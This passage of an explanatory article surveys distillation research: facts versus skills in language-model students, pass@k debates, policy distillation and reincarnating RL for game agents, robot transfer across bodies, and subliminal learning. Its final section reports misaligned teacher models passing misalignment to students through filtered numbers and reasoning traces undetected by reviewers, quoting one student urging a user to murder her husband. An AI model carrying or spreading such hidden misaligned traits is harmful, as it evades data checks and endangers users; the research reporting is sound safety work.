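Tang and Yang also tested distillation on real questions, with a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. One teacher had learned the answers to 809 questions about information from 2026, too recent for the student's pretraining, and answered 84.55% of them correctly. The student answered 11.25% correctly before distillation and 9.64% afterwards, even though distillation used the same questions. In competition mathematics, a teacher that scored 43.78% raised the student's score on 201 new problems from 17.41% to 23.88%, a gain of 13 problems and about a quarter of the gap between them.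 Part of that gain may be chance, because distilling from the facts teacher, which was worse at mathematics than the student, also added four problems.

A random table is an extreme kind of fact, because many real facts are connected to things a model already knows, which may make them easier to pass on. Using tables in the right order is also a narrow kind of skill. Every synthetic run used the same random seed and trained LoRA weights, and every teacher was a further-trained copy of its student. Tang and Yang cite a self-distillation study in which a model learned new facts from a copy of itself that had extra information in its prompt. Still, the split between skills and facts resembles NVIDIA's results for Nemotron 3 Ultra, where on-policy distillation closed most of the gap in tool use but only 17% of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam.

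### New abilities or easier access to old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL and distillation add abilities to a model or make existing ones easier to reach. The usual test is pass@k with a large $k$, which estimates the model's coverage of a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

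Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and a harder one 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving it at least once falls from about 96% to 50%. The trained model is better for someone who asks only once, but it can no longer solve the harder problem.

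*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better when given one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

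A model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to grade-school problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had reached the right answer on 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The researchers concluded that current RL mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, while distillation can add new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

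Others argue that RL can discover new solutions if the tasks are unfamiliar enough and training lasts long enough. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, suggests that both sides may be right about different models. RL sharpens what a model already does well but may produce new behaviour at the edge of the model's competence.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* has some evidence that distillation expands the range of problems a student can solve more than RL does. From the same starting model, on-policy distillation raised pass@64 (the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts) from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 AIME, while RL left both unchanged. However, each AIME set has only 30 problems, so each gain amounts to one more problem solved.

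Broader tests of on-policy distillation give mixed results. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, tested eight student-teacher pairs. Single-attempt scores rose in all eight. With 1,024 attempts, however, three of the four mathematics students scored 2.5 to 7.9 points lower than before distillation, while the fourth gained 4.3. Both programming students improved at their largest number of attempts, by 7.2 and 17.8 points. On-policy distillation can therefore narrow the range of problems a student solves, as RL can. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the teacher is better on every problem, because an update that helps with some problems can hurt others.

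On a single attempt, the two students that Ge and colleagues trained on factual questions improved only from 9.5% to 10.5% and 10.7%. With 1,024 attempts they gained almost nine points, which seems to conflict with Tang and Yang's results. But one right answer in 1,024 attempts is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, since it may only have varied its guesses more.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, questioned whether the student needs a teacher. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on only the least probable fifth of the tokens it generated, and replaced the teacher's grades with a fixed penalty of −0.5. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose about as much as with on-policy distillation. When they used a fixed reward of +0.2 instead, the model collapsed into garbled text. They then refined the method by making the penalties larger where the student's predictions were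 less certain. This version beat on-policy distillation by 16.77 points on the 2024 AIME and more than doubled the original model's pass@32 on all three mathematics tests.

Pass@k rose a great deal here without a teacher, so a rise in pass@k does not prove that a student has learned something from its teacher. The choice of student may explain part of the effect. Ding and Zhang had switched off Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before answering. During training with the fixed penalty, its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens. The Qwen team had already trained its small models to reason at length, so the penalty may mainly have restored that behaviour.

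In other cases the teacher clearly matters. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that a student lost everything it had gained from RL when an earlier version of itself graded it, and a uniform penalty on unlikely tokens wouldn't explain that. In the tree experiment, the student also had very little existing ability for distillation to bring back. Before distillation, Qwen3-4B solved only 1.45% of trees with the shapes used in training, even with 32 attempts. Tang and Yang didn't try the penalty without a teacher on their trees, which would test Ding and Zhang's explanation more directly.

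### Same-origin and cross-origin teachers

A student can also apply what it learns well beyond the problems it trained on, depending partly on its teacher's base model. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared same-origin teachers, which come from the same base model as the student, with teachers from other base models. The main students were DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

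Students trained only on English mathematics problems with same-origin teachers came close to their teachers' level on Chinese mathematics, on long problems made by joining several short ones, and in programming. Training on programming or science prompts also improved mathematics. Teachers of other origins helped mainly with the kind of problem used in training. The student with 7 billion weights became much better with the same-origin teacher Polaris-7B than with Light-R1-14B, which was more accurate but had a different origin.

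The student seems to have learned the teacher's way of reasoning, because the answers to particular problems hardly mattered. Problems the teacher failed in all four attempts were as useful for training as problems it solved every time. A student can inherit a teacher's weaknesses in the same way. JustRL-1.5B is worse at science than the student it taught, and distilling from it lowered the student's science score even when all the prompts were mathematics.

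Origin may not fully explain the results of these comparisons, because the cross-origin teachers were also larger than their students, while the same-origin teachers were the same size. A different origin doesn't rule out a good result, since Li, Zuo and colleagues found that a larger teacher from a different base model could help a lot after extra RL.

A same-origin teacher influences many subjects, so combining several teachers involves a trade-off. Sending each prompt to the specialist in its subject avoids conflicting grades, but Li and colleagues found that each teacher still influences the student in other subjects. They used JustRL-1.5B as the mathematics teacher and Nemotron-1.5B as the teacher for science and following instructions. As JustRL's share of the prompts grew, the student's scores in science, programming and following instructions fell towards JustRL's lower level. When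 the two teachers swapped subjects, the scores still moved towards the level of whichever teacher had the larger share.

In another run, adding mathematics prompts made the student worse at mathematics. The cross-origin Light-R1-14B taught mathematics, while the same-origin Polaris-7B taught science and instruction following. Polaris is also very good at mathematics, and the student learned mathematics from it through the science and instruction prompts. Giving Light-R1 a larger share of the prompts left fewer for Polaris, which was the more effective teacher. Developers therefore have to check each specialist in every subject, and also for unwanted traits, which can pass more easily between same-origin models. These experiments combined only two teachers at a time, and NVIDIA got gains in many subjects with more than ten, so the conflict doesn't make merging impractical.

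### Choosing a method for facts and for skills

Forward KL looks like the better choice for new facts. Since it didn't matter who wrote the text, a developer can approximate forward KL by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers, without the teacher's probabilities. The LLaMA models that got better at factual questions in 2023 learned this way.

To learn skills, the student should train on its own attempts, with a teacher of the same origin if a good one exists. Reverse KL is the usual choice of loss, but forward KL did almost as well on the trees. Forward KL on the student's own attempts may therefore suit a task that needs both new facts and new skills, although the evidence comes from small models and an artificial task.

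Training problems aren't usually labelled as facts or skills, so a developer may have to choose between forward and reverse KL based on how well the student already does on each problem. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, had the student and teacher each attempt every training problem eight times. They used forward KL on problems that the teacher sometimes solved and the student never did, and reverse KL on problems that the student solved, but less often than the teacher. They skipped the rest. For a student with 0.6 billion weights, 23% of the problems fell into the first group and 54% into the second. For a student with 1.7 billion, the shares were 7% and 36%.

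At all three student sizes, this approach had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared when it included added rules for choosing which tokens to train on. Its pass@k results were more mixed, so a developer who cares about the range of problems a student can solve would still need to measure that range separately.

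## Passing on behaviour between game-playing agents and between robots

A language model can make thousands of attempts at a mathematics problem at once, and each failure uses only some computation. A robot arm learning to fold shirts makes one attempt at a time, its motors and grippers wear out, and someone has to reset the shirt after each attempt. Simulation avoids the wear and the resetting, but an agent (a system that acts in a game or other environment) can need billions of simulated steps to learn. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that repeating the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, would cost an outsider about $3.2 million in computing.

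A new agent can reuse three things from an older one. The first is its policy. The second, which many agents have, is an estimate of how much reward to expect from a situation, or from each action available in it. The third is the log that training programs often keep of the agent's experience, which records each situation, the action taken, the reward and what happened next.

### Policy distillation and kickstarting

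*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) applied distillation to agents that played Atari video games. Each teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the last few frames as input and gives every possible action a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward after that action, with later rewards counting for less. The DQN normally takes the action with the highest Q-value.

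As the teacher played, a program stored the frames and Q-values in a memory that held 10 hours of play. After each new hour of play, the student trained for 10,000 rounds on samples from the memory. Each student learned from 500 hours of play in total, less than half of what its teacher had needed.

Q-values are not probabilities, so the researchers converted them with the same temperature formula that language models use for their scores. If three actions have Q-values of 10.00, 9.98 and 9.90, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, from which the student learns little about which action to choose. At 0.01, the temperature that worked best, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero. On the game Breakout, students trained on these sharpened probabilities reached 95% of the teacher's score. Students that copied the raw Q-values reached 34%, and students that learned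 only the teacher's best action reached 78%.

Averaged over ten games, a student with a quarter of the teacher's weights achieved 108% of the teacher's score, one with 7% of the weights achieved 102%, and one with 4% achieved 84%. But a small DQN that learns by trial and error does considerably worse than a large one, so a large network may be more useful for finding a good policy than for storing it.

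Rusu and colleagues also distilled ten teachers, one per game, into a student network four times the size of a single teacher. The student averaged 89% of its teachers' scores, ranging from 32% on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest. In early tests, a DQN that practised all ten games directly did no better than chance on most of them. Developers of language models now merge specialists for similar reasons. Policy distillation is still in use, and *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) extends it to mobile networks, with the aim of making the student much more compact.

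A student that only imitates has little reason to improve on its teacher. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combined imitation with RL. The student plays, and at every step the teacher supplies the probabilities that it would give to each action in the student's situation. Training minimises

$$\ell_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_k \, H(\pi_T, \pi_S)$$

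The first term is the ordinary RL loss. The second term is the cross-entropy between the teacher's policy $\pi_T$ and the student's policy $\pi_S$, which is smallest when the student's policy matches the teacher's. The weight $\lambda_k$ sets the teacher's influence at training step $k$ and can fall to zero.

The team used 30 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, including mazes and laser tag, and scaled the scores so that 100 meant human performance. A small network trained without a teacher then taught a larger one. These are the scores after 10 billion frames:

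| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Small teacher | 39.7 |
| Large network, no teacher | 51.9 |
| Large student, teacher's weight stays at 1 | 41.2 |
| Large student, weight falls to 0 over 4 billion frames | 53.1 |
| Large student, weight falls to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
| Large student, weight adjusted automatically | 56.9 |

When the weight given to the teacher stayed constant, the student got stuck near the teacher's level. To adjust that weight automatically, Schmitt and colleagues trained several students at once, and the weaker ones periodically copied the network weights and settings of the better ones. The teacher's influence was almost gone after 2 billion frames.

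The automatically adjusted student reached a score of 30 about seven times as fast as the large network without a teacher, but a score of 50 only 1.5 times as fast. The teacher had also used 10 billion frames, more than the 8.1 billion the large network needed to reach 50 alone. Kickstarting, like other forms of distillation, is therefore useful mainly when a teacher already exists.

Specialist teachers helped more. With a separate expert for each task, the student scored 73.8 and reached a score of 50 nearly ten times as fast as without a teacher. In laser tag against a single opponent, rewards were so rare that even the specialist for that task learned nothing. The student still learned the task because another specialist had mastered the version with three opponents, where rewards came more often. A language model has the same difficulty when its coverage is so low that it never solves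 a problem by itself.

### Reusing logged experience and value estimates

Offline RL trains an agent on a log without any new trials, so the agent can't test its estimates for actions that the log doesn't contain. If every driver in a log brakes before a sharp bend, the agent can only guess what would happen if it accelerated, and a guess that is too optimistic goes uncorrected. A common remedy, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers the estimates for actions outside the log relative to those in it.

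Agarwal and colleagues tested CQL on ten Atari games by training a student on the last million steps of a teacher's log, about 1% of the teacher's own training experience. The student recovered about half of the teacher's advantage over random play. Further practice improved it only slightly.

An old agent's reward estimates can also help a new one. RL usually compares the reward from an attempt with a baseline, such as the average of the 16 attempts in DeepSeek's method. In many other methods, the baseline is the agent's own estimate of the reward it can expect, which is almost random at the start of training. Rahman and Xue (2023), in *Accelerating Policy Gradient by Estimating Value Function from Prior Computation*, mixed in an older agent's estimate:

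$$b(s) = (1-w)\,V_{\text{new}}(s) + w\,V_{\text{old}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, and the weight $w$ usually falls during training. Since the baseline doesn't depend on the chosen action, an inaccurate old estimate adds noise but doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction on average.

When the old and new tasks were identical, the new agent reached a high score in 2 million steps instead of 8 million. However, developers seldom need to train an agent on the same task again. Estimates from a simulated walker that had learned to stand gave a small but consistent improvement in learning to run.

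### Passing a mediocre policy to a different kind of agent

A researcher who has trained an agent for weeks may want to try a better network or learning method, but can't simply copy the weights if the new network has a different shape. Agarwal and colleagues call reusing such earlier work "reincarnating RL". They focused on a difficult case, in which the old agent supplies a policy and the new one has to learn Q-values.

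A policy contains only part of what the new agent needs. Suppose the teacher chooses "left" 90% of the time and "right" 10%. At a temperature of 1, a student with Q-values of 2.2 and 0 has these probabilities, but so does one with Q-values of 102.2 and 100. Imitation can't distinguish between the two, although they predict very different rewards. Q-learning, by contrast, trains the student to satisfy

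$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

on average, where $r$ is the reward for action $a$, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. A student can imitate its teacher perfectly with Q-values that break this rule. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this conflict is why some students collapse when the teacher's influence ends.

In their main comparison, the teacher had practised for 400 million frames, about a week of computing for each run. The student had 10 million frames and lost its teacher after 6 million. Both were DQNs, but the student received only the teacher's action probabilities and final log. On a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the teacher, a student without any help scored about 0.39. Existing methods had these results:

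| Method | How the student used the teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Mixed the teacher's log with its own experience | Slightly better than no teacher |
| JSRL | Took over after the teacher had played the start of a game | No better than no teacher, and worse after long starts |
| Offline pretraining | Learned from the log, then practised | About half the teacher's level |
| Kickstarting | Imitated the teacher while practising | Dropped when the teacher's influence ended, and never surpassed the teacher |
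| DQfD | Learned from the log with a penalty for departing from the teacher's action, then practised | Dropped severely when the teacher's influence ended |

JSRL probably failed because the student rarely reached the teacher's situations by itself, and so got little practice at correcting its own mistakes.

The team's own method, QDagger, combines Q-learning with DAgger's idea of correcting a student in the situations it reaches. It minimises

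$$\mathcal{L}_{Q} - \lambda_t \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_S(a \mid s)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{Q}$ measures how far the student's Q-values break the Q-learning rule and the second term measures how poorly the student imitates the teacher. The student first trains on the teacher's log with both terms, so it begins its own practice by visiting situations similar to the teacher's. It then plays for itself, still with both terms, while the teacher's weight falls.

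On Atari, the weight depended on how well the student was doing:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(1 - \frac{G_S}{G_T},\; 0\right)$$

$G_S$ and $G_T$ are the average returns (total rewards) of the student and teacher. A student that earns a quarter of the teacher's return has a weight of 0.75, and one that has caught up has a weight of zero. After 6 million frames, the weight is zero regardless of the student's return. Adding up the actual rewards over three steps before relying on a Q-value also helped students recover after losing the teacher.

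QDagger was the only method whose student surpassed the teacher within 10 million frames, and it did so in 75% of runs. In a separate test, a more modern student trained by imitation alone roughly matched the teacher. Combining imitation with Q-learning gave better results, but the student soon stopped improving if the teacher's weight stayed constant and kept improving if the weight faded.

The size of the benefit varied by task. On Atari, the modern student surpassed its DQN teacher within 5 million frames. The same agent without a teacher needed about 100 million frames to match what the student achieved in 50 million. In a simulated humanoid running task, the student was ahead for the first 10 million steps before an agent trained from scratch caught up.

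The balloon task was closer to a real application. A balloon in the stratosphere can change its height but has no propulsion, so the agent has to find winds that keep the balloon within 50 km of a ground station. The teacher, Perciatelli, had trained for 40 days in a detailed simulator. None of the new agents matched it after 10 to 12 hours of training from scratch. With QDagger, one new type of agent matched Perciatelli and another surpassed it. Copying Perciatelli's weights and fine-tuning them worked even better, perhaps because Perciatelli's training had covered a wider region than the students' training did. These results are averages of only two runs, but they suggest that a developer who can keep the old network should try fine-tuning first.

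The student's performance also depends on how its teacher behaves. Two teachers with similar Atari scores produced students of different quality. Agarwal and colleagues left out games in which rewards are very hard to find, because a DQN learns too little there to be a useful teacher.

### Training a language model to move a robot

Robot developers often begin with a vision-language model trained on text and images. Such a model can already recognise a spoon and understand a request to pick it up, so the robot data mainly has to teach movement. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, represented movements as tokens, so a model that generated text could also generate movements.

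Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a later design by the American company Physical Intelligence. It joins a 4-billion-weight model from Google's Gemma 3 family to a smaller network with 860 million weights that produces movements. At each stage of a task:

1. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables".
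2. The smaller network starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a sequence of 50 movement commands.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then plans again. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so this happens two or three times a second.

As in pretraining on text, the model learns to make the recorded behaviour more probable. But the recordings include clumsy demonstrations, failures and earlier models' attempts, which the robot should not repeat. Physical Intelligence therefore labels each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies fast movement, a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

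This labelling allows earlier models to be distilled into a new one through their old logs. Some of the recordings came from specialist models that had each practised a single task with RL, such as making espresso or folding laundry. Without further training on any one task, π0.7 performed about as well as these specialists, and it completed more laundry and boxes per hour. Removing either the labels or the earlier models' attempts made it worse. In a separate laundry experiment, adding lower-quality demonstrations improved the model when it had the labels but could harm it otherwise.

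### From one robot body to another

Robots differ in their number of joints, reach, grippers and cameras, so a movement that works for one may be impossible for another. Open X-Embodiment, a dataset from 2023, combined recordings from 22 robots at 21 institutions, covering 527 skills. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a model trained on this shared data beat the original method in four of five settings where a robot had little data of its own. Where data was plentiful, it did not beat a model trained for the specific robot.

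Fine-tuning a model on a small amount of data from a new robot is the more cautious approach. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind adapted a model from the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot to a two-armed Franka. The adapted model succeeded 63% of the time on average. On the tasks used for fine-tuning, it did about as well as a model trained for a single task, or slightly better. It did much better than the single-task model when the team changed the objects' shapes, their starting positions or the scene's appearance, so the first robot's data seems to have helped mostly with unfamiliar conditions.

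Google DeepMind's successor to Gemini Robotics controls three robots (ALOHA, the Franka and the humanoid Apollo) with one set of weights. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested each robot on tasks for which only another robot had training data. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly. Adding the other robots' data helped Apollo most, since it had the least data of its own, and helped ALOHA less, since it had plenty. Motion Transfer, a training recipe intended to align the movements of different robots, increased the benefit for ALOHA and the Franka. It did less for Apollo, perhaps because a humanoid is too different from the other two.

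Physical Intelligence tried a harder task with π0.7. It had collected most of its folding data on small, light robots and none on a two-armed UR5e, which is larger and heavier. The model still succeeded in folding T-shirts on the UR5e 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, controlling the UR5e remotely, succeeded 80.6% of the time. On a measure that gives credit for partly finished shirts, the operators scored 90.9% and the model 85.6%. These were the operators' first attempts at folding shirts with the UR5e, so practised operators might well do better.

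π0.7 also changed its technique to one that suits the UR5e's larger arms. Operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped the cloth from directly above. The folding improved further when π0.7 was given pictures from a separate image model showing what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

Academic groups have tried simpler ways of making different robots look alike to a model. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), the model specifies where the robot's hand should go instead of how each joint should turn. After training on a six-joint UR3 arm, it succeeded 63.9% of the time on that arm and 62.2% on a seven-joint Flexiv arm. However, Ai and colleagues saw no noticeable benefit from using hand positions in Physical Intelligence's earlier models, so the choice may matter less for models that have already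 learned from many robots.

Another approach is to edit recordings so that they appear to show the new robot. *OXE-AugE* (2025) reports success rates of 26–65% across four robots with this method, while policies trained only on the original robot performed much worse when moved to another.

### Where transfer between robots fails

*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a review, concludes that current methods still struggle when a new robot is physically very different from those in the training data. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) likewise says that earlier results were mixed for robots that handle objects. *Physical AI* says that a common file format can't solve the problem, because the model also needs a workable way to match one robot's sensors and movements to another's.

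*Being-H0.5* (2026) reports that a robot called Adam-U sometimes completed tasks that the training data showed only other robots doing, but it claims no more than a "non-zero success rate". The model was substantially worse at controlling several robots when its developers left out pretraining on movement data from people and many kinds of robot.

Even identical robot arms can respond differently to the same command if their controllers differ. A controller is the program that turns a command into motor forces, and a stiff one follows commands more closely than a soft one. If a model commands the hand to move slightly below a table's surface, an arm with a stiff controller presses hard, while one with a soft controller wipes gently. The camera images look the same, so a model trained on data from both arms gets contradictory examples of what the command does. *Cross-Controller Transfer via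 In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) addresses this by giving the model a short history of its commands and the resulting movements, from which it can infer how the current controller behaves.

The evidence for transfer is harder to judge because Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence tested their own models on tasks they chose. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) argues that calling a robot "unseen" reveals little about how hard the transfer was. It distinguishes robots that can reproduce the same hand movement with different joints from robots that need a different strategy. The move from the UR3 to the Flexiv seems closer to the first case, and shirt folding on the UR5e closer to the second.

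Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks and 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They acknowledge that they can't always tell what is new, because their large dataset may contain related skills that nobody deliberately recorded. Novelty is easier to judge for shirt folding, because the company knows which robots it used to collect its folding data.

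## Unintended traits and lost safeguards

Physical Intelligence labels its clumsy robot recordings so that a model can learn from them without copying the clumsiness. This works because a person watching the recording can see what is wrong. But language models can also pick up a trait from training data in which nobody can find any sign of it. *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues, described this effect in July 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in April 2026.

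### A liking for owls, passed on in numbers

The main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a language model a system prompt, a standing instruction ahead of the conversation, that tells it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
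4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the journal version, reports that student models named their GPT-4.1 teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same one 12% of the time. This control rules out the possibility that training on number lists alone changes what a model says about animals. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code.

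Cloud and colleagues then used misaligned teachers, models that give harmful answers their developers would not want. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the students still became misaligned. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote reasoning traces for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only traces that reached the right answer and contained nothing harmful. Only students of the misaligned teacher became misaligned, not those of aligned teachers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from one student's reply to a user who said she had had enough of her husband.

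Poor filtering doesn't seem to explain these results. The researchers read many of the examples and asked language models to find the hidden trait, but neither method reliably detected it. The effect also depended on which model the student was based on. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved copy. The numbers therefore seem to contain patterns that affect only models with closely related weights.

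### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and a little training changes the teacher's weights by $\varepsilon d$, where $d$ is the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's output on any input.

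If the student minimises squared error, the core of the argument is short. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for that input. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about $\varepsilon J d$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top} J d$$

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

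$$d \cdot \Delta \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input was. If a small training step increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step either increases the student's preference for owls too or leaves it unchanged.

For example, a simple model might have two weights, both equal to 1. It multiplies each of its two inputs by the matching weight and adds the results. A question about owls has the inputs (1, 0), and a question about numbers has the inputs (1, 2). Training raises the teacher's first weight to 1.1, so its answer to the owl question rises from 1 to 1.1 and its answer to the number question rises from 3 to 3.1. The student trains only on the teacher's answer to the number question. With a step size of 0.1, its weights become 1.01 and 1.02,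 and its answer to the owl question rises to 1.01.

A student with a different origin might have weights of 1 and 2. It would answer 5 to the number question. A step towards the teacher's answer of 3.1 would therefore lower its first weight to 0.81, and its answer to the owl question would fall, even though the teacher's had risen.

The theorem covers only one small step by a student whose teacher has barely changed, whereas real students take hundreds of steps or more. It also gives no minimum size for the effect. The overlap is zero if the number question doesn't use the first weight, and even a real movement towards the teacher may be too small to show up in the student's answers. The theorem also doesn't prove that students of other origins are immune. It applies to the owl experiment only by analogy, because the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only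 in its system prompt.

The researchers also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits in the ordinary way. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs, on images that weren't handwritten digits. It still classified over half of real digits correctly, compared with about a tenth for guessing. Hinton's student in 2015 had recognised 3s without seeing any, but it had seen other digits and the teacher's probabilities for them.

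The one-step theorem can't fully explain the result of the digit experiment, because training takes many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) attributes the result to the student's updates staying aligned with the teacher's trait throughout training.

### The dispute over LoRA

Other groups found the effect hard to reproduce with public models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the system prompt and the rank (in effect, the size) of the LoRA adapter. Their main student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 number sequences. Before training, it named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared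 when they used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. The student had trained with its default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". When the researchers questioned the rank-32 student, the wolf's share fell to 19.9% under a prompt that named ChatGPT instead, and to 12.9% with no system prompt. Switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" also removed most of the effect. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on LoRA.

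Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the second part of that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly, so LoRA isn't necessary for transfer.

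The proposed explanation is that a student can predict the numbers either by memorising them or by adopting the teacher's bias, which makes the same numbers more likely. More examples make memorising harder, and a low-rank adapter has little capacity for it, so both push the student towards the bias. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values have the same effect. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times transferred the bias much less than adding new sequences did, as expected if the student can memorise repeated sequences instead.

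This is quite strong evidence against the claim that LoRA causes the effect. It doesn't answer the objection about system prompts, because Feng and colleagues questioned their students under the same prompt as in training. They also report each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show what can happen rather than what a developer should typically expect. However, they report that LoRA and large datasets make transfer more likely, and both are common in practice.

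Researchers are also unsure what the student learns. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that it learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts the model's hidden units in one direction and has much the same effect as the teacher's system prompt. They extracted such vectors for various animals and added them directly to the model. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the model prefer those animals, and those preferences also did not pass from teacher to student. Vectors worked less reliably on text from other models, which would explain why it matters which model wrote the text.

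In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suspect that the transfer comes from accidental connections in the weights, unrelated to the meaning of owls or numbers. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise barely changed the model's own preferences but made the transfer considerably stronger.

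### Paraphrases, neighbouring traits and other base models

Number lists are unusual training data, but *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary sentences, varying the animal and the content of the text. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as microscopes, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A GPT-4.1 nano student then trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases. When the teacher's favourite was the dolphin, the student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of a neutral teacher did. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the effect for owls could have been chance.

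The content of the sentences hardly mattered. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the rise. A developer who removes all praise of dolphins from a dataset, or even adds criticism, can still end up with a model that likes dolphins. Gisler and colleagues tested only one model. They also did not have people check the paraphrases, so slight differences in meaning may remain.

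A student may also acquire a trait similar to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's output changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. They varied the type of trait, the model family and the kind of data, which included numbers, chemical symbols, mathematics solutions and Python code. In 75.3% of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's preferred answer. For example, training on the output of a teacher that preferred vermilion raised the student's probability of answering "vermilion" by only about 17%, but raised that of "red" roughly 54,000-fold, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Testing the student only for a preference for vermilion would have detected almost no change.

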